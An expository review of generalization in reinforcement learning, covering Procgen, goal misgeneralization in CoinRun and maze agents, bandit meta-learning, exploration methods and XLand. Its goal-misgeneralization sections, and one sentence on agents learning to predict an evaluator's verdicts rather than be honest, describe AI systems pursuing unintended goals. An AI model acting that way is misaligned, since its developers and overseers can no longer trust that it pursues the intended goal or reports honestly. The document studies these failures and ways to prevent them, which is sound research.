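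In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. Cobbe and colleagues then tested them on levels in a random order, concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, and called the earlier success "an illusion of meaningful progress".

The fixed order makes the course predictable and also keeps the number of different levels very small, since an agent that never passes level 20 has trained on at most 20 levels. The agent also plays the first level in every episode and the later ones much less often. CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels already had a generalization gap of 33 points, so poor results from 20 are to be expected. The experiment shows that a rising score on a fixed course is poor evidence of skill, which is a problem for the Atari results that the design imitates. It doesn't show that a fixed order would do harm if agents got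 through thousands of levels.

### Skill at one game, and trial and error

These experiments are good evidence that training on varied levels of a game produces skill that carries over to unseen levels of that game. For a fixed amount of training, that skill generally grows with the number of training levels. A high score still leaves some doubt about what the agent has learned. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent that just runs right scores as well as one that heads for the coin. Later researchers moved the coin to tell the two apart.

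The gap can also be misleading without a comparison with random play. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on 200 levels of Heist, a maze game in which the player collects keys to reach a gem. After 25 million steps, the agents completed about 69% of the training levels but only 30% of unseen ones, while random play completed 32% of the same unseen levels. The agents were therefore no better than chance on new levels, although the 39-point gap alone would suggest that they had learned a skill and lost only part of it. Keshari's agents had a small training budget. They may also have had trouble seeing the keys and passages, since Trumpp and colleagues' agents did better on Heist with a sharper picture.

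Heist resembles the locked room with five keys, except that the player doesn't have to try keys to find out which one works. Each key opens the lock of its own colour, and the keys the player holds appear in a corner of the screen. In Procgen generally, the layout changes from level to level but the rules stay the same, so an agent can learn the rules during training, store them in its weights, and doesn't need to test them again in a new level.

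The standard Procgen agents could hardly experiment, because they acted on the current image and had no memory of what they had tried. Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to need little memory, and in most of them agents with memory scored about the same as agents without it.

Keshari's results suggest that some of these agents get unstuck by chance. A tester can either sample actions from the policy's probabilities or always choose the most likely one. On unseen levels of Miner, sampling scored 5.9, about five times the score of random play, while always choosing the most likely action scored 0.6, which was worse than random play. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness can repeat a failing move indefinitely, like the agent at the locked door. Several buttons have the same effect in Miner, which could also lower the score by splitting the probability of a good move between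 them, but the score did not recover when Keshari grouped those buttons together. Keshari found eleven published Procgen codebases that test on unseen levels, and all of them sample actions for this type of agent, so their scores include whatever the randomness contributes.

Researchers later used Procgen to test methods that make agents explore, but the level-count experiments recorded only scores. They came closest to measuring a general habit in CoinRun-Platforms, where agents had memory and needed to search for coins. After training for about six billion steps on unlimited levels, an agent averaged 20 points per level, and Cobbe and colleagues describe it as having "a robust ability to explore the level". The researchers trained separate agents for their maze game, which also rewards methodical search, so it is unknown whether the habit of searching platforms for coins would have helped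 in a maze.

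## CoinRun with the coin moved: capable agents that pursue the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin in CoinRun to see whether agents had learned to seek it or only to run right. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 Procgen CoinRun levels, all with the coin beside the wall at the far right. They then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

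In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's successes were probably coins that lay in its path. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that their agent's average reward barely changed. Unlike Langosco's agent, theirs had a memory, so a lack of memory doesn't explain the failure.

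This is goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that the training reward was not meant to teach. It differs from reward misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the agent scores highly by doing it. In CoinRun the reward was right, since only the coin earned anything, and the agent scored badly once the coin was moved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin to explain how an AI system's goals can differ from its developers' intentions.

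### Failures of skill and failures of goal

Cobbe and colleagues found that training on more levels closes a gap in skill. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, usually more than enough to close that gap, and the agents' failure showed up only on test levels where the coin was not at the end. An agent can therefore learn the wrong goal and still have almost no generalization gap as researchers usually measure it.

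Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in an order it did not know, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it could often follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it competently, was penalised repeatedly and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

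This agent observes its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following the bot and try another order. Following someone who knows the way is often useful, but here the agent followed the bot instead of experimenting.

### Mazes, lines and keys

Langosco and colleagues staged the same kind of failure in three other games. In each, they changed one thing between training and testing.

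| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

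The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time in the maze with a line, following colour over shape. Whether that is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward fits "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well.

In the keys and chests game, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. The agent learned to collect every key when keys were scarce, because that was a good plan. When keys were plentiful, it still fetched the half it couldn't use, though this only delayed the reward. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that show how many it holds.

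Researchers designed these tests to produce failures, so the tests reveal little about how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues make the same point about many of their own examples, though they had not set out to make the agent that followed the wrong bot fail. Another unplanned case occurs in *Pong*, where the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes how agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

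### Why more levels of the same kind don't help

Let $V_{\text{coin}}(\pi, \ell)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ gets on level $\ell$ if touching the coin earns the reward, and $V_{\text{end}}(\pi, \ell)$ the return if reaching the end earns it. When the coin is always at the end, the two are equal on every level, and so are their averages over $N$ levels:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{\text{coin}}(\pi,\ell_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{\text{end}}(\pi,\ell_i)$$

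This holds for every policy and any number of levels. Training changes the weights only in response to reward, so a million more levels would not favour one goal over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point and applies it to honesty. An agent rewarded by an evaluator may learn to predict the evaluator's verdicts rather than to be honest, even if every verdict during training was correct.

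The goal the agent learns then depends on which one is easier. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that rely on simpler features or that give more frequent signs of progress. Running right is probably easier to learn than finding a small object on the screen, and it helps the agent from the start.

Levels that break the coincidence do change the reward. Going by Armstrong and colleagues' result, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 41% of levels where it has moved. If 2% of the training levels are like that, the agent loses about 0.8% of the available reward ($0.02 \times 0.41$). Heading for the coin loses no reward on the other 98% of levels, so training favours the coin consistently, though by a small margin. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of randomly placed coins, 2% was enough to improve the agents' behaviour greatly, and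 larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in new levels.

Other tasks need much more of this kind of variety. In the maze with cheese, Langosco and colleagues widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent improved gradually but kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

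Shah and colleagues found something similar in a grid game where agents earn points for apples, lose points to monsters, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. When run for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though shields had never earned a reward. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced the game after the monsters were gone, behaved much like agents trained on 200 steps.

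### Does the agent have a goal?

An agent might run right because it is trying to get somewhere, or because it has learned a tendency to press right and jump over whatever is in the way. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares these explanations. It asks how likely the agent's path $\tau$ would be if it came from something pursuing a goal, and how likely if it came from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal:

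$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ is a possible device, and the $\eta$ terms are the weights given to each goal and device before seeing the path. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

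The researchers checked this on scripted paths in a small grid. The calculation gave a probability close to 100% that a path straight to the goal's old position came from something pursuing a goal, but only 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, and in CoinRun the answer would also depend on whether the list of devices included "move right and jump over obstacles". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) criticises the definition for making goal-directedness precise but leaving "low reward" undefined.

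By Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, whether or not it represents that task internally. They also require the agent to be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could learn that task quickly with a little more training. The CoinRun agent seems to meet this requirement, since a version of Armstrong and colleagues' agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels after 100,000 more steps, 0.05% of its original training.

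By this definition the CoinRun agent has a goal, but the evidence about its workings suggests something closer to a tendency. Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through the wall at the end. An agent with the goal of reaching the end should have stopped there or come back, but this one carried on to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues ran further tests of CoinRun agents in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) and found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

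*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time and otherwise often headed for the corner. Three measurements of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the route.

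Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer of the network, that track where the cheese is. Replacing the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 values to a high number often sent the agent to the matching spot in the maze, but some spots were much harder to steer it to, especially those far from its usual route to the corner.

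A fixed tendency to move up and right could not be redirected like this. The maze network has something closer to multiple destinations that it uses its navigation skills to reach. It may have learned to track the cheese because it had to find the cheese within the 5-by-5 area during training, whereas the CoinRun agent never had to look for the coin.

### Which goals agents learn

It would be hard to say that agents had learned any goal if their behaviour in new situations were erratic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. Some agents were trained on one goal throughout, and others on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.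 They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairs that they had not used to calculate the scores. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, so the agents' preferences were mostly consistent, although the training did not require this.

Agents kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained first to reach a red cross and then a black ring would still tend to value red things and crosses. Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour in the yellow gem test. Image-processing networks often favour shape, but the two results show that this preference varies across games and networks.

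Brown and Young also predicted these preferences from the training history alone. Their model has one adjustable number for each of ten features, such as "red" or "cross", and simulates how training on a goal raises the numbers for that goal's features. The numbers rise at different speeds, with some spillover between features. After they fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same kind of network in simple mazes, so the method is untested on systems with more complicated goals.

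### Preventing it

The moved-coin experiments suggest adding levels where the coincidence doesn't hold, but designers may not know which coincidence to look for. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find such levels automatically. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the unintended goal can reduce reward, as when the cheese is not in the corner.

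Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In practice, training stops short of the best policy. If it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha$ is at most $\varepsilon$, it can stop at an agent with the wrong goal.

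The alternative is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected return. An adversary picks levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them to reduce it. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, those levels have high regret and the adversary picks more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels, provided the agent can see the whole level.

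In experiments with three grid games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one made up about 10% of training levels in two of the games and 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing ones. The most flexible method, which also edits levels to make new ones, succeeded in all three games even with one distinguishing level in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best possible score for each level.

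Without that information, the method estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. In the keys and chests game, agents rarely do well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and those levels seemed to have little regret. The method then did worse than ordinary training. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues have since developed an estimate that better identifies difficult levels, especially in large environments (*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, 2026).

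These methods also need the reward to be correct on the unusual levels and the adversary to be able to reach them. If the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, an adversary that can only replay levels it has already drawn will never find one, but an adversary that edits levels can find one if its edits can move the cheese.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal after training, without any reward on the new levels. Their proprietary method collected images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two guesses about what the reward was for: reaching the end or getting the coin. A person picked the right one, and the agent trained a little longer on it to reach the 71.7% result. When nobody chose and the agent pursued both goals, it got the coin in 65.4% of levels.

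An agent could also ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor, and this consistently improved their scores. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. That would follow if the internal state doesn't represent the coin, because the agent then couldn't tell that the coin had moved.

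## Why unfamiliar tasks reward experimentation: bandits and guessing games

An agent benefits from experimenting when tasks differ in ways it can't see, unlike CoinRun levels, which all share the same rules. The simplest example is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The player has several machines and a limited number of pulls, and each machine pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Trying a new machine may reveal a better one, but it uses up a pull that could have gone to the best machine found so far.

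### Learning to play slot machines

Two papers from 2016 trained networks with memory on large numbers of bandit problems: *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). In RL², each problem has its own hidden payout probabilities, which stay the same for a fixed number of pulls. After every pull, the network receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. Its memory lasts until the problem ends and then starts afresh. Training maximises the total reward over a whole problem, averaged over the problems that might come up:

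$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

Here $M$ is one set of machines, $\rho$ is the distribution it comes from, and $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ over all the pulls in that problem.

No machine is better than the others across problems, so storing "pull machine 3" in the weights would be useless. The weights can instead store a procedure for sampling the machines, remembering the results and settling on a good one. The network gets no extra reward for sampling, but it samples because doing so raises later rewards in the same problem. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this incentive as implicit in the objective.

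Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed bandit algorithms. The greedy rule always pulls the machine with the best estimated payout. UCB1 adds a bonus to the estimates of machines it has rarely tried. The Gittins index also counts the value of what a pull might reveal, and is the ideal strategy for a closely related version of the problem. The table gives the average total reward.

| Problem | Random | Greedy | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
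|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 pulls, 5 machines | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 machines | 49.9 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 10 machines | 249.0 | 395.0 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 pulls, 50 machines | 249.6 | 402.8 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 pulls, the greedy rule does almost as well as anything else, so deliberate sampling adds little. With 500 pulls and 50 machines, RL² scored 36 more than the greedy rule but 25 less than the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins index, it matched the index's score. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

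Wang and colleagues got similar results with two machines and 100 pulls. Their network beat UCB1 and another standard algorithm, Thompson sampling, but not the Gittins index. They also built a problem in which the player must give up some immediate reward to get information. Of eleven machines, one pays 5 and nine pay 1. The last pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the machine that pays 5. The player has five pulls. Pulling the last machine first earns 0.55 on average and then 5 on each of the other four pulls, a total of 20.55. Searching the other ten machines one by one earns 11 on average. The network learned to pull the informative machine once and then go straight to the best one.

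In another test, the agent repeatedly chose between two photographs that had never appeared in training. One earned a reward and the other a penalty throughout the episode, and the photographs swapped sides at random. The agent had to guess the first time, but after that it always picked the rewarded photograph.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* gives a more general account of these results. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that agents trained this way on bandit and prediction problems act much like ideal agents that update their beliefs by the laws of probability. They also found that the two kinds of agent compute in similar ways.

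However, both the ideal strategy and the learned one depend on which problems the agent trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of machines whose payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a pull on either machine gave information about both. These agents learned a way of experimenting that suited such pairs. They did well on other pairs of that kind, but on unrelated machines they did worse than agents trained on unrelated machines.

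### Levels the agent can see but has not learned

A bandit's payouts are hidden from the player, but a Procgen level is mostly visible on the screen. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent on a new level still faces a hidden-information problem. After 200 training levels, many different rules for reading the screen fit everything the agent has seen, and these rules may disagree about a new level. The picture contains enough information to work out the correct action, but the agent has not seen enough levels to do so reliably.

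A decision problem with hidden facts is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call theirs an epistemic POMDP because the hidden fact is something the agent has failed to learn. At the start of each episode, the model draws an environment $M$ from all those that fit the training data $D$, with more plausible ones more likely. The agent sees the screen but not which environment came up. Its expected score on new levels is then

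$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $P(M\mid D)$ is the probability of $M$ given the training data. This has the same form as the RL² objective, with possible environments in place of possible slot machines. The best policy for new levels therefore generally needs memory, even if a policy without memory can play every training level perfectly.

A guessing game shows why. An agent must label a picture, can guess repeatedly, and learns after each guess whether it was right. Its training supports beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three possible labels. If it repeats the likeliest label, it succeeds half the time and otherwise fails forever. If it moves on to the next likeliest label after each failure, it always succeeds within three guesses, and the average number is

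$$1\times 0.5 + 2\times 0.3 + 3\times 0.2 = 1.7$$

Any other order takes longer on average. Starting with the second label, for example, raises the average to 1.9. An agent without memory can't cross off failed labels, so its best option is to guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label, here about 42%, 32% and 26%.

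| Way of guessing | Right on the first guess | Right within three guesses | Average number of guesses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeat the likeliest label | 50% | 50% | No finite average |
| Best random guessing without memory | 36% | 73% | 2.9 |
| Move on after each failure | 50% | 100% | 1.7 |

If the agent gets only one guess, only the first column matters. Its chance of success is $0.5\pi_1 + 0.3\pi_2 + 0.2\pi_3$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability of guessing label $i$, and this is highest when the agent always picks the first label. It has no incentive to experiment because it has no later guess in which to use what it learns from a failure. Similarly, an agent with only one pull has no reason to choose Wang and colleagues' informative machine, which earns 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the other ten earns 1.4. With two pulls, starting with the informative machine is already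 better.

Ghosh and colleagues ran the guessing game with photographs of clothing and ten labels. They trained an agent on 10,000 photographs, allowing up to 20 guesses per photograph and penalising each wrong one. On new photographs, the agent chose one label and repeated it until the episode ended. Two altered versions did better, one by guessing at random after a first failure and the other by trying the labels from most to least likely. All three scored the same on the training photographs, so training did not favour the better strategies, much as CoinRun's training did not favour going for the coin.

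Variety in training doesn't always produce experimentation. Once an agent has mastered every training level, it no longer makes mistakes on them, so it gets no practice in recovering. Training on more levels of the same game reduces its mistakes on new levels but doesn't teach it how to respond to the ones it still makes. Bandit training does teach this, because each problem has a new set of hidden payouts that the agent can't learn in advance.

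### Adding exploration on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tried to supply the missing practice with a method called LEEP, which trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each one for straying from a combination of all four. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. On a familiar level, the four policies favour the same action and the combined policy takes it. On an unfamiliar level, they may favour different actions, and the combined policy then tries several instead of repeating one.

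With 200 training levels per game, LEEP beat the standard agent on unseen levels of three of the four games tested and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, replaced LEEP's random choices with trained exploration. Their method, ExpGen, trains ten policies on the game's reward. An eleventh policy, which has memory, earns reward for reaching screens unlike those it has already seen in the episode. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a few steps, which may lead to a place where the ten agree again. The table gives scores on unseen levels after training on 200 levels.

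| Game | Standard agent | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |

A win in Maze or Heist is worth 10 points, so ExpGen's average scores mean it solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels. The gains were largest in these games, where the agent has to find its way around. Exploration added almost nothing in CoinRun, where running right is usually enough, and ExpGen did worse than the standard agent in Plunder, a shooting game. For each game, Zisselman and colleagues separately chose how many of the ten policies had to agree, which may have inflated ExpGen's scores.

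Exploration carried over well to new levels. After training on 200 mazes, the exploring policy scored 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training ones, while agents trained on the game's reward scored 38.8% lower. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that training on reward teaches one route, which a network can memorise, while exploring is more varied and so harder to memorise. When they replaced the exploring policy with random actions, ExpGen's Maze score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, so about three quarters of its advantage over the standard agent depended on exploring well.

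An example from Ghosh and colleagues helps explain why random actions do so much worse. An agent walks down a path that forks ten times, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right, with equal probability. A policy that picks a side at random at the first fork and then sticks to it reaches the goal half the time. If it also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of the other nine forks, it succeeds only 19% of the time ($0.5\times0.9^9$). Randomness helps at the first fork, where the agent is uncertain, but lowers its chance of success at the other nine.

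LEEP and ExpGen show that exploration is useful on unfamiliar levels. They are poor evidence that broad training produces exploration, because their designers built it in, through a combination rule in LEEP and a special reward in ExpGen. ExpGen also trained a separate exploring policy for each game, so its results don't show whether exploration learned in one game would help in another.

### When experimentation pays

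Experimentation pays only if tasks differ enough in what they hide. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a bandit with two machines. One always pays nothing. The other has an average payout $\mu$ that changes from task to task, following a bell curve centred on −1, so it is usually a bad choice. Suppose that a single pull reveals $\mu$ exactly. The test costs 1 on average, and afterwards the player earns $\mu$ on every pull if it is positive and nothing if it isn't. The test therefore pays for itself after

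$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu, 0)]}$$

further pulls. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 2, this is about 3 pulls. If the standard deviation is 1, it is 12, and if it is 0.5, it is 236. The variety that matters is in the hidden payout, and a player who meets tasks with little of it does better never to test the machine at all.

Real pulls are noisy, so testing takes more of them. Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best amount of testing for many combinations of noise, variety and number of pulls, and trained RL² agents on the same combinations. As calculated, agents trained on some combinations learned to test the uncertain machine, while agents trained on others always chose the safe one, with a sharp boundary between these combinations. Near the boundary, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights split into a group that tested and a group that never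 did.

The agent also needs time to use what it finds. Lange and Sprekeler trained agents in a small maze with three rewards. Those trained on short episodes walked straight to a small reward whose position never changed, while those trained on longer episodes searched for larger rewards whose positions varied. Agents did worse when tested on episodes longer or shorter than those they had trained on. Similarly, Duan and colleagues' agents trained with two attempts at each 3D maze, and on new mazes their successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first attempt and 39 in the second, but between 43 and 44 in the third, fourth and fifth.

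*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tests how repetition and memory affect a small language model fine-tuned to play three-machine bandits. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a player who knows the best machine gets 1. When the machines stayed the same for 30 pulls on average, the agent scored 0.70. When they changed after every pull, it scored 0.04, indistinguishable from random play. This was inevitable, because what the agent learned from one pull was no use for the next. Memory also mattered. With the machines again staying the same for 30 pulls on average, the agent scored 0.55 when its memory held 64 tokens (the units of text the model reads), but −0.05 when it held 32.

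Rentschler and Roberts also trained agents to value only the immediate reward, which should have removed any reason to gather information for later. In the bandits, these agents still tried different machines and did about as well as agents that valued later rewards. The researchers attribute this to the agent choosing almost at random when it has little evidence in memory, and less randomly as evidence builds up. This is useful, but it isn't experimentation in the full sense, because the agent doesn't choose actions for what they will reveal. But in a grid world where the agent had to find a route around holes to a goal, valuing later rewards raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

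The agent must be able to tell whether an attempt worked. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's inputs, its performance fell to chance on every bandit problem. Evidence other than a reward can also work. In the guessing game, the agent could infer from the game continuing that its last guess was wrong.

An agent can have all of this and still fail to learn a general habit if it trains on too few tasks. Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and goal of the Procgen mazes, so that an agent had to discover them by bumping into things. They trained an agent with memory on 128 of these mazes. It solved 85% of them but did no better than random play on new ones, because it had memorised routes instead of learning how to search. Training on more tasks of the same kind should make memorising harder, which in this case would directly favour experimentation.

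Training can also fail to produce exploration even when exploring would increase reward. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, used a bandit in which one machine always gives a reward of 0.5. The other machines average 0 as a group, but the best of them gives more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, RL² earned 56.1 on average, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. In four of the five training runs, the agent never left the safe machine. An untrained network can't yet make use of a good machine when it finds one, so exploration early in training only lowers reward, and the network learns to avoid exploring before it learns to benefit from it. RL² did well when the safe machine gave 0.

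Norman and Clune avoided this problem by training one policy to explore and another to exploit what the first had found. Together, the two policies earned 127.7. Norman and Clune suspect the Adaptive Agent may have the same weakness as RL², since its developers reported that it always tried to maximise its score in the current episode, but they did not test this.

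## XLand: how the agents were trained and how far they generalized

The bandit experiments varied only the payouts within one kind of problem, whereas XLand, the 3D environment that DeepMind presented in July 2021, varies the landscape, the goal and the other players from task to task. This variety makes memorising harder, but it also makes it harder to start learning, because an untrained agent in an unfamiliar landscape rarely satisfies its goal and so gets almost no reward. Much of Stooke and colleagues' training process deals with this problem.

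### Worlds, players and goals

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the other players. The world is a landscape of tiles at different heights, connected by ramps, with loose cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Worlds of 9 by 9 tiles alone allow more than $10^{16}$ landscapes. Each of up to three players carries one of two gadgets. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time.

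The game gives each player a goal. Goals use four relations: "near" (within a metre), "on" (touching a floor of a particular colour), "see" and "hold". Applied to the players, the objects and the floors, these relations produce 212 basic statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere", each of which is true or false at any moment. A goal joins such statements with "and" and "or", and can also require that a statement be false. An example from Stooke and colleagues uses four:

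- $\phi_1$: I am holding a purple sphere
- $\phi_2$: I am near a yellow sphere
- $\phi_3$: I can see an opponent
- $\phi_4$: the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere

The goal $\mathbf{g}$ has two options, and either one earns the reward:

$$\mathbf{g} = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

$$r_{\mathbf{g}} = \max\left[\min(\phi_1, \phi_2),\ \min(\phi_2, \phi_3, \phi_4)\right]$$

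A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The minimum over an option's statements is 1 only if they are all true, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option is true. Suppose the player stands empty-handed near the yellow sphere and sees an opponent who is also empty-handed. The first option gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the reward is 1. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, $\phi_4$ becomes 0 and so does the reward. The player earns the reward at every step while the goal holds, so it can earn at most 900 in an episode.

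A goal has up to three options of three statements each, which allows more than $10^{18}$ different goals. Many of them conflict when two players meet. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is to stay out of sight. XLand can therefore generate goals as easily as layouts, which most earlier environments could not do. The final agents played about 700,000 games in only 4,000 worlds, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021).

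The agent receives a picture of what is in front of it, some information about its movement and anything it is holding, its last action, and its own goal. It never sees the other players' goals. The part of the network that chooses actions never sees the reward either, so the agent has to compare the picture with its goal to tell whether it has succeeded.

The agent had direct help in learning to make this comparison. One part of its network predicts which statements in the goal are currently true, and the simulator supplied the correct answers during training. When an XLand agent stops on reaching its goal, it is therefore using a skill its designers trained on purpose, as well as whatever it learned from the variety of tasks.

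The network also handles "or" in a special way. The best possible return on a whole goal can't be lower than the best return on any one of its options:

$$V^*(\mathbf{g}) \geq \max_i V^*(\mathbf{g}_i)$$

The agent estimates the return it would get from pursuing each option alone. If one of these estimates exceeds its estimate for the whole goal, the network shifts towards acting as though that option were the only one. DeepMind named this design GOAT, for "goal-attentive agent".

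### Tasks neither too easy nor too hard

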